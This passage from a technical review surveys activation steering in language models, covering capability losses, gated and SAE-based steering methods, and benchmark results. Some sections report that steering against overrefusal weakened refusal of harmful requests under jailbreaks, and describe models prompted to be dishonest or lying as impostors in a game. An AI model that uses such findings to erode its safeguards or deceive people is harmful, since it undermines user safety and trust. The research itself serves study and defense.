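The 42 of 56 settings without a statistically clear drop in GSM8K accuracy may well have lost accuracy too, because the test used only 64 questions. A 10-point drop is then a difference of six or seven answers. If steering changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the questions, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 11 points each way, which is too wide to detect a typical loss.

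The perplexity test is more precise, with 32,768 scored tokens per model, and its results fit the theory better. Across the 56 settings, the increase in cross-entropy had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength η, compared with 0.57 for GSM8K losses. So η predicts general damage fairly well but damage to a particular skill less well, at least when a small test measures that skill.

Finally, Raj had the models write freely on 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. Another model graded how strongly each response showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, without being told whether the response came from a steered model. The average sycophancy score moved as intended, from 2.29 unsteered to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, so the vector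 meant to make the model more truthful seems to have made it less truthful. One possible reason is that any steering of that strength makes a model less accurate. However, the difference is small, and no human checked the grades.

Raj reran every answer that reached a limit of 2,056 tokens with a limit of 4,096, and 12 still didn't finish. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from the 24 answers steered away from refusal and five from the 24 steered toward hallucination, even though both settings had passed selection on the three protected benchmarks. Raj excluded these prompts before grading, so the average scores leave out the worst failures.

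### Why early MMLU checks found little damage

Before these studies, researchers usually checked for side effects by running MMLU with the vector added. Panickssery and colleagues did this at strengths of 1 and −1 and found no significant effect. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) also reports benchmark performance. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that steering generally preserves knowledge and mathematical ability.

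Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) write in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that their own work consistently found losses in performance, often large ones, and that many papers either don't measure the loss or measure it in ways that understate it.

Raj's results show that steering can largely preserve multiple-choice scores while harming written reasoning. With a 3-point limit on losses, 44 of the 55 steered settings stayed within the limit on all three multiple-choice benchmarks when tested on new questions. The same set of settings lost 10 points on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, so running only the multiple-choice benchmarks would have missed this loss. Of those three benchmarks, HellaSwag was often the closest to its limit in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, and MMLU was the most sensitive in only a minority of the models.

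Degradation also depends on steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues ran their MMLU check at a fixed, fairly mild setting, while Raj's procedure searched for the strongest setting with acceptable degradation. If degradation grows with the square of strength, raising the strength from 1 to 2 quadruples it. That rule holds only near zero, but it is clear enough that stronger steering does more damage. Yang and colleagues also found that combined side effects in Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it generally grew as the target concept became more prominent.

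In a recent study, Goyal and Daumé found that mild steering caused little measurable loss. They tried to reduce overrefusal, in which models reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five kinds of steering vector on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each, they chose the strength that gave the widest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, a criterion that doesn't favor steering harder than the task requires. Changes on MMLU and GSM8K were statistically insignificant in all but one case.

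With 500 questions per test, some sizable changes were not statistically significant. For example, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55% to 48% on MMLU with a difference-of-means vector. Gemma-2-2B scored zero on GSM8K even without steering, mostly because it ignored the required answer format, so steering couldn't lower its score. Goyal and Daumé say that more lenient grading gave similar scores with and without steering.

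The exception was a Qwen2.5 7B vector trained directly on example answers. With this vector, MMLU fell from 62% to 33%, GSM8K fell from 19% to 2%, and the perplexity of the model's answers rose from 3.8 to 16. Compliance with harmless requests improved by only 4 points on one test set and fell by 2 on another. The other four vectors improved compliance by 7 to 10 points on the first set and 34 to 38 on the second, with far less damage. Steering along a poor direction can therefore severely damage a model's capabilities while barely changing the behavior it targets.

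### Damage to closely related behavior

General benchmarks may also miss the side effects of steering. There is no obvious reason why a vector that makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests would affect its algebra, but it might well affect how the model handles harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, which means changing only what the engineer intended, into three parts. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behavior, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means it keeps that related behavior even under unusual or hostile conditions, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

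These are their results for the difference-of-means vector, before and after steering. The safety scores run from 0 to 1, based on a model trained to detect harmful content:

| Model | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
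| Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The models stayed about as safe as before on plain harmful requests, except Llama 3.2 3B, whose safety dropped significantly. When a jailbreak preceded the request, safety fell in all four models and halved in Llama 3.1 8B. Safety under jailbreaks also fell with the other four kinds of vector. These declines under jailbreaks occurred even though Goyal and Daumé had included refusals of harmful requests among the positive examples to preserve that behavior.

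Their explanation is based on activations in Qwen. Putting a jailbreak in front of a harmful request disguises it by making its activations resemble those of harmless requests. The steering vector pushes toward compliance along the direction from harmful to harmless, and a disguised request's activations are already close to the harmless end. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a plot of two dimensions of one layer. They also found a similar weakness in models steered to rely on a supplied document over their own memory, which became easier to mislead with irrelevant documents.

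Raj measured this kind of spillover among his seven behaviors by steering one at η = 0.2 and recording the change in another. The average absolute change was 0.036 at 42% of the way through the network and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths he tested. Steering also worked best at about 42% depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, so an engineer who picks the layer with the most effect on the target behavior in those models may also be picking the one with the most effect on other behaviors.

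Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate scores did not show this difference. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that a vector aimed at one behavior overlaps with others. If they are right, results from pretrained models overstate how precise steering is in the fine-tuned assistants that people use.

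## Steering methods built to do less damage

Plain steering adds the same vector αv at every token, even where it isn't needed. Researchers have tried to reduce the damage by keeping the steered activation at its original length, by training a better direction v, and by varying the strength α from token to token. Some of these methods do less damage partly because they steer less.

### Keeping the activation's length fixed

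An engineer can rotate an activation toward v instead of adding to it. If x and v are orthogonal, a rotation by an angle θ gives

$$x' = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is v scaled to length 1. By Pythagoras, x′ is as long as x. Adding αv and then shrinking the sum to the original length gives the same result, with tan θ equal to the relative strength η. At η = 1 the angle is 45° and the original content keeps 0.71 of its size, exactly as it does when the next layer normalizes an ordinary steered activation. So the rotation doesn't protect the content at the layer that reads it next.

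At η = 3, ordinary steering makes the residual stream about 3.2 times as long. If later layers add updates of their usual size, those updates are less than a third as large relative to the stream as they would normally be. Rotation doesn't change the stream's length, so the updates keep their usual relative size and later layers have a better chance of correcting the disturbance.

Another option, angular steering, rotates only the part of the activation x that lies in a chosen plane and leaves the rest unchanged. But the size of that part limits how strongly the method can steer, so a token whose activation has little in the plane will barely change. Some of the protection against damage may therefore come from steering less.

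Steering can still damage text when activations keep their original length. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) preserved activation lengths in every steered run, and also clamped activations and penalized repetition. When they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token, the perplexity of its answers to AlpacaEval instructions still rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.91 to 0.68. All the steered runs used the same corrections, so the results don't show how much they helped.

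Other methods limit a different quantity, such as activations along one direction, to stop a persona from drifting, or KL divergence, when steering reasoning.

### Training the direction

The difference-of-means recipe never checks what text its vector produces. ReFT-r1, the trained method that Wu and colleagues tested on AxBench, instead looks for a vector that makes good example responses probable. For a prompt q and a response y that contains the target concept, it minimizes

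$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_t \log p\,(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t};\; x \rightarrow x + \alpha v)$$

RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering) uses pairs of responses, with and without the concept, and trains a vector to make the intended response more likely relative to the other. Once trained, the vector steers the model like any other, by adding a constant αv.

On the AxBench tests at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means vector scored 0.322 overall, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and a RePS vector scored 0.892. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.178, 0.509 and 0.606. The overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from expressing the concept more strongly.

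Heyman and Vandeputte remove that ambiguity by comparing trait scores at the same coherence. The table gives average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination at a coherence of 80 out of 100, with steering at a single layer:

| Model | Difference of means | Constant vector trained on responses | Constant vector trained on activations | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 72.5 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
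| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

Training the vector on responses, with a loss very close to ReFT-r1's, produced far more behavior change at the same coherence in both Llama models, but slightly less in Qwen. When Heyman and Vandeputte raised the coherence target to the level of prompted answers, the trained vector produced more behavior change in all three models.

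However, an output loss covers only the text in the training set, and the loss above doesn't penalize a vector for changing the model's answers to unrelated questions. The one vector that badly damaged a model in Goyal and Daumé's experiments was also trained on example answers.

### Learning the strength from a prompt

The last column of the table is Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), which learns how strongly to steer each token by imitating a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte took responses that Llama 3.2 3B had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, ran them through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A constant vector can't reproduce that pattern, so PSR uses

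$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\,v$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so PSR does not steer a token when w·x + b is negative. Training adjusts w, b and v together. One version trains the steered activations to match the prompted ones as closely as possible, at the steered layer and every later layer. Another trains the steered model to give the prompted response a high probability. For the persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte first discarded responses that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

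The methods in the last two columns of the table use the same activation-matching loss and are compared at the same coherence, so the gap of 10 to 12 points in trait score in each model comes from varying the steering strength by token. The advantage nearly disappears when steering acts on all layers. At the higher coherence target, a constant vector at each layer scored 95.8 in Llama 3.2 3B and 83.6 in Qwen, while PSR scored 92.5 and 83.9. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model moves constant steering to the appropriate tokens in later layers.

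PSR also preserved more coherence than an earlier method by Stolfo and colleagues when both were used to make models follow formatting rules. The earlier method, which shifts each token's activation to a set distance along v, got Gemma-2-2B-it to comply 39.1% of the time with a coherence of 88.8. Single-layer PSR reached 39.0% with a coherence of 92.9. In Phi-3-mini the compliance rates were again almost equal, at 29.0% and 29.3%, and coherence was 86.5 for the earlier method and 91.3 for PSR. PSR did not consistently beat prompting on these rules.

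### Steering only the tokens that benefit

Suppose that steering token t at strength $\alpha_t$ brings a benefit of $s_t\alpha_t$ and a cost of $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$, the pattern that theory predicts for mild steering. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, show that the best way to spend a fixed total cost is

$$\alpha_t \propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

In an invented example with c = 1, two of ten tokens have a benefit of s = 1 and the other eight don't respond to steering. Steering all ten at strength 1 gives a total benefit of 2 and total damage of 5, while steering only the two that respond gives the same benefit and reduces the damage to 1. If all ten responded equally, constant steering would be optimal, and a gate (a rule that decides when to steer) could only make the result worse.

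Zhou and colleagues derived this for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. In their version, t is a step. In one such model, MDLM, the features for a text's topic were half formed after 2% of the steps, and those for its sentiment after 23%. The same algebra applies to tokens if the total cost is the sum of each token's cost. This holds only approximately, because later tokens depend on the steered states of earlier ones.

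Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether the choice of tokens matters by fixing the vector, the strength and the share of tokens they steered. Their Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) steers a token only if its activation is far from the desired behavior:

$$x' = x + m\,\alpha v, \qquad m = 1 \text{ if } x \cdot u \le \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here u is a direction that points toward the desired behavior, and the threshold τ sets the share of tokens that the method steers. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes recent tokens into account. It steers each token with probability

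$$p_t = \mathrm{clip}(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t;\ 0, 1)$$

where $e_t$ is how far the token falls short of a target level, $\bar e_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and $p_0$, $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ are constants. A long drift away from the target therefore attracts more steering than one stray word.

These are the AlpacaEval results for Gemma 2 2B under toxicity reduction. The last column is how often GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one:

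| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| Half, by CFP | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% |

CFP and CLABS beat random steering on behavior as well as quality. At the same share of tokens, both methods changed toxicity, fear and sadness more than random steering did, in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, the shift was two to three times as large as with random steering. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the shift from steering every token while steering about half of them.

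Another gate in the study steered the tokens where the model was least certain what came next. When it steered a fifth of the tokens, GPT-5 mini picked the resulting answers 58.6% of the time, the best rate of all. But the gate preserved quality by barely steering, as its behavior change at that setting was among the weakest.

### Gates that measure how much steering a token needs

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1. Their method, DSAS, can scale many kinds of intervention. For a simple steering vector, its rule is

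$$x' = x + g(x)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

The gate g is a logistic regression classifier that estimates the probability that an activation comes from undesired text. For toxicity reduction, it was trained at each layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences. A separate set of non-toxic sentences helped determine v.

They then swept the strength and reported the lowest toxicity at which perplexity on Wikipedia rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3% of its original value:

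| Model | Unsteered | Constant vector | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

MMLU scores for the two methods were almost identical (for example, 73.05% and 73.02% in Qwen2.5 7B), so DSAS changed behavior more for about the same measured loss of capability. At a global strength of 1, DSAS preserved capabilities but left toxicity slightly higher, so it preserved them partly by steering less. The gain in the table depends on trading that preserved capability for stronger steering.

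Wikipedia and MMLU contain little toxic text, so the gate should stay mostly closed on them, which makes them a poor test of text quality when it opens. In one example, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas. With a constant vector, a story about an old man in a forest turned into a discussion of computer code. With DSAS at twice the strength, the model continued the story normally. But after a sentence about a monkey that eats bananas, the gate opened as it should and the text stopped making sense, moving on to files and a variable called m.

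GAPS aims to reduce the damage where a gate is open. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, keep a token-level gate such as DSAS but also choose which entries of the activation to change:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, g(x)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(x) \odot v\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and both masks consist of zeros and ones. The separability mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ is fixed and keeps only entries whose values reliably differ between undesired and desired examples. The posterior mask $m^{\text{post}}$ changes with each token. The method fits one bell curve to each entry's values in undesired text and another to its values in desired text, and the mask keeps the entry if its current value is more likely under the undesired curve. For example, if an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread, the mask keeps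 it only when its value is above 1.

In Gemma-3 4B, Fereidouni and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by up to 5% and the average probability of the correct MMLU answer to fall by up to 3%. Toxicity was 6.52% without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS plus both masks. Using both masks took up more of the allowance, raising perplexity from 16.06 to 16.54, whereas DSAS alone lowered it to 15.76. A clearer comparison is between DSAS alone and DSAS with only the posterior mask, which cut toxicity to 1.26% and perplexity to 15.29 and left the MMLU probability almost unchanged (0.572, against 0.573 for DSAS alone).

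### A gate that opened on neutral text

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to counteract system prompts that told a model to be dishonest or dismissive. They compared three rules:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) adds the same αv to every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves a token to a fixed target if it is on the wrong side of a threshold.
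- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects such a token across the threshold, so its push depends on how far away the token is.

To apply the two gated rules, they measure a token's position along the steering direction, $\rho = x \cdot \hat v$. If ρ is below the threshold m,

$$\text{StTP: } x' = x + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad\quad \text{StMP: } x' = x + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

and otherwise x stays as it is. The target s is the average position of the aligned training responses plus α standard deviations. A logistic regression on aligned and misaligned responses supplies both the direction and the threshold.

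The table shows the settings that Herbster and colleagues chose for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100, and the unsteered trait scores are those under the malicious prompts:

| Method | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| SwFC | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
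| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

For compassion, StTP lost 4 points on MMLU while SwFC lost 7, but StTP also raised compassion by 3 points less. For honesty, StTP lost 16 points on MMLU, more than steering every token did, and raised honesty by only 2 points more. StMP lost only 3 points on MMLU, but its honesty score was much lower, so its smaller loss may come at least partly from steering less. Herbster and colleagues didn't try a higher strength, so there is no StMP result at an honesty score of 75 to compare.

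They trace StTP's loss to the threshold. In Llama, tokens in ordinary text, such as MMLU questions, fell below or around it, so StTP treated them as dishonest. The classifier was trained on 50 scenarios, each with an honest and a dishonest answer. Those examples can be used to separate confessions from cover-ups, but not to predict which side of the threshold a chemistry question will fall on.

An example with invented numbers shows why StMP did less damage. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the honest average is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At StTP's chosen α of 36, the target is 1 + 36 × 0.1 = 4.6, so a dishonest token at −1 is pushed by 5.6 and a neutral token at −0.1 by 4.7. At its chosen α of 4, StMP pushes the dishonest token by 8 and the neutral one by only 0.8. If a small error puts a token on the wrong side of the threshold, StTP applies nearly its full push, while StMP applies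 a very small one.

The problem did not recur in Qwen3.6-27B, where honesty steering with StTP changed MMLU scores by at most about 0.6 points. But StTP only raised honesty from 31 to 66 in this model, while SwFC raised it to 80, so StTP's small effect on MMLU is partly due to weaker steering.

Herbster and colleagues also had copies of Llama play *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players. Steering the impostors toward honesty with StTP raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty because, they write, the method causes no measurable loss of capability. But StTP lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have been playing worse. The increase to 80% under StMP is easier to attribute to honesty.

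When the threshold works, it can preserve much more of the model's answer quality. In a later test with Llama prompted to produce insults, SwFC raised its non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0 and StTP raised it to 83.1. At the strength SwFC needed, a judge preferred its AlpacaEval answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. For StTP, the rate was between 44% and 51% at every strength tested. The AlpacaEval runs steered a slightly later layer than the toxicity runs, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

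### What a gate must detect

A gate has to distinguish unwanted behavior from everything else the model might do, which is harder than distinguishing it from its opposite. The gate's training data therefore needs neutral text of the kind the model will handle, such as code, algebra and other languages. DSAS includes a control set for this purpose, but its 32 sentences cover very little of that range.

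The quadratic rule for mild steering roughly indicates how accurate the gate must be. Suppose the gate wrongly opens on a fraction $f$ of neutral tokens, and the engineer uses $k$ times the strength of the ungated method. The damage to neutral text is then about $fk^2$ times that of the ungated method. If the engineer doubles the strength, the gate must open on fewer than a quarter of neutral tokens to reduce the damage. At triple the strength, the limit is about 11%.

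The classifier also has to classify single tokens, but DSAS and StTP train theirs on averages over whole sentences or responses. Individual tokens vary more than averages do, so a threshold that separates the averages perfectly can still misclassify many tokens. In DSAS, an uninformative classifier that outputs 0.5 everywhere does limited harm, because the method becomes constant steering at half strength. A classifier that is confidently wrong about neutral text does much more harm, as the honesty results show.

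Cases the gate misses also matter, because they reduce the behavior change and tempt the engineer to raise α. Jailbreaks are a likely source of missed cases. Goyal and Daumé suspect that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests in the activations. If so, a gate could stay closed when the model needs steering.

An engineer can measure both kinds of error before steering anything by running the gate over labeled text and counting how often it opens. A few hundred MMLU questions would probably have exposed the fault in the honesty gate on Llama.

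## Sparse-autoencoder features versus dense steering vectors

A gate reduces damage by steering fewer tokens, but a difference-of-means vector still includes unwanted differences between the examples used to compute it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid them, because it splits activations into thousands of features. If each feature represents one thing, an engineer can steer with only the one they need.

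### How a feature becomes a steering vector

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations a, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices W and constants b are learned, and σ sets most feature activations to 0 and keeps the rest positive. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE has 24,576 features, eight times as many as the activation has entries, and at most 32 can be active at any one token.

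Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of one feature, and the reconstructed activation is a sum of the active features' directions. An engineer can steer toward feature $i$ by adding $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream, as with any other steering vector. "Sparse" refers to how few features are active, and most entries of $d_i$ are usually nonzero.

The engineer can instead clamp the feature, which means setting $a_i$ to a chosen value c before decoding. If the engineer then adds back the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the result is

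$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - a_i)\,d_i + e = x + (c - a_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping is therefore ordinary steering at a strength of $c - a_i$. A typical feature is inactive at most tokens, where its activation $a_i$ is 0 and the strength is $c$. So clamping a feature to a high value of $c$ steers nearly every token at about the same strength, and nothing switches the steering off on neutral text.

### Why one feature should do less damage

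Suppose a difference-of-means vector of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along the direction that causes the behavior and 0.8 along unrelated directions. To match the effect of a length-1 vector that points only along the causal direction, an engineer has to multiply the mixed vector by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If damage grows with the square of strength, the mixed vector does about 2.8 times as much damage for the same benefit.

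Adding even a perfectly pure feature makes the rest of the activation a smaller share of the total, so steering with a feature does less damage to capabilities only because it needs less strength. This advantage also depends on the engineer picking a feature that causes the behavior and whose direction overlaps little with others. Some overlap is unavoidable because the SAE has 24,576 features for Phi-3 Mini's 3,072-dimensional activations. At most 3,072 directions can be mutually orthogonal in that space.

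### Labels describe what activates a feature

Engineers usually find a feature by its label, which another language model writes after reading texts that activate the feature. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tests 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their labels did not reliably predict the effects of steering. Raising the steering strength of a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by 3.9%.

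Some labels did match. Steering toward "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced overall bias by about 3% without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

A feature can have a correct label and still be useless for steering. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, which usually follow the month in a date.

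### Choosing features by their effect on output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, test whether a sparse-autoencoder feature is an input feature or an output feature. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. An input feature activates on those tokens, and an output feature makes the model write them.

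To compute a feature's output score, they run the model once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. A feature for "hair" scored 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. A feature for "primary" scored close to 0. It had no clear effect at medium strength, but at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary".

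Arad and colleagues gave input and output scores to 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input features dominated the first half of the network and output features the last third, and few features scored highly on both. An output-score threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, so an engineer who chooses a feature by its label alone has a good chance of picking one that barely steers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 roughly doubled how often steered text contained the promoted tokens.

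The output score suits concepts with their own vocabulary. Honesty and brevity have few characteristic words, so a feature that controls one of them could score badly.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related problem with selecting features by how well their activations correlate with a behavior. Across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest correlations weren't the best for steering. One cause may be feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several similar features. Adding the related features back may help, but the resulting vector is again a mix of features.

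### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly. If the engineer passes the edited reconstruction to the next layer and doesn't restore the error, the steered activation is

$$x' = x + \alpha d_i - e$$

The extra term −e removes whatever the SAE failed to capture, even when α is 0. Arad and colleagues steer this way, so any damage in their experiments combines the effects of the feature and the missing content. An engineer can avoid the problem by adding $\alpha d_i$ directly, as Chalnev and colleagues do, or by restoring e, as O'Brien and colleagues do.

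### Effects on other features

Steering one feature changes others in later layers. For a small push, the change in a later feature's activation $u_j$ is approximately

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla u_j(x) \cdot d_i$$

where $\nabla u_j(x)$ is the direction in which $u_j$ increases fastest. The more later features have such directions overlapping with $d_i$, the more of them steering disturbs.

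*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured the side effects of steering with 300 features in each of four models. Each feature's direction was added at a strength of 1 to the last token of many short texts. Stability is 1 if steering always shifts the next-token scores along the same line, and near 0 if the direction of the shift depends entirely on the text. Collateral is the number of later features that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on token scores.

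Duan then tested whether easy-to-compute statistics, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbors', could predict which features would steer cleanly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral than those predicted to be messy, but their stability was about the same, at 0.220 and 0.212. Both numbers are low, so even the cleaner features had quite different effects from one text to another. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference in collateral was only about 4%. The best single predictor also changed from model to model, so an engineer would have to refit the screening method for each model.

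Engineers want some of the changes that steering causes in other features. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with a wedding feature, features for marriage, visiting family and famous couples became more active in the resulting text. The largest change caused by the month feature is less clearly useful, because it was in a feature that was active on 45% of tokens and had no clear meaning. Duan didn't test dense vectors, so these results don't establish whether a difference-of-means vector would disturb more features or fewer.

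### Capability losses from single features

Anthropic found that none of the 29 features significantly reduced accuracy on MMLU or PubMedQA (a test of biomedical questions) at steering strengths from −5 to 5. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. Within it, the anti-abortion feature still raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the tests were all multiple-choice, and Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, so small losses could have gone unnoticed.

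O'Brien and colleagues had worse results when they tried to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then clamped candidates to high values and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. The harmful and safe requests in this table come from WildGuard, which includes adversarial prompts:

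| Method | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Text usually began to change only when the clamp value went above 10, and by then MMLU accuracy had dropped by 10 points. Unlike in Claude 3 Sonnet, no range of clamp values changed the text without a large loss of capability. Neither reconstruction error nor refusals can explain the losses, because the researchers added the error back and found no refusals among the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other.

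In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 60% to 80% but cut MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. The damage isn't specific to refusal features. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy reduced accuracy even more in some settings, and the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

The steered Phi-3 Mini refused more harmful WildGuard requests than the prompted one, so the table doesn't compare them at equal behavior change. On multi-turn jailbreaks, the system prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, while clamping the feature to 12 reduced it to 32.6%. The prompt lowered the MMLU score by 0.8 points, and clamping the feature lowered it by 32.8.

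The difference from Anthropic's results may come from the SAEs. The one for Claude 3 Sonnet had millions of features, which might separate concepts more finely. Neither study varied the size of the SAE to test this.

### Auto Steer against prompting

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user types a request such as "be funny". Auto Steer generates examples with and without that behavior, finds several SAE features that distinguish them, and optimizes a value for each feature, then steers with all of them at once.

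They tried 14 requests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, including humorous, concise, empathetic, technical and misleading styles. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini graded behavior and coherence from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested a prompt containing the request, and the prompt and Auto Steer together:

| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
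|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No control | 2.782 | 4.568 | 64.1% |
| | Prompt | 2.981 | 4.625 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.338 | 2.241 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.860 | 2.524 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No control | 3.089 | 4.945 | 85.5% |
| | Prompt | 3.108 | 4.945 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.571 | 3.894 | 73.4% |
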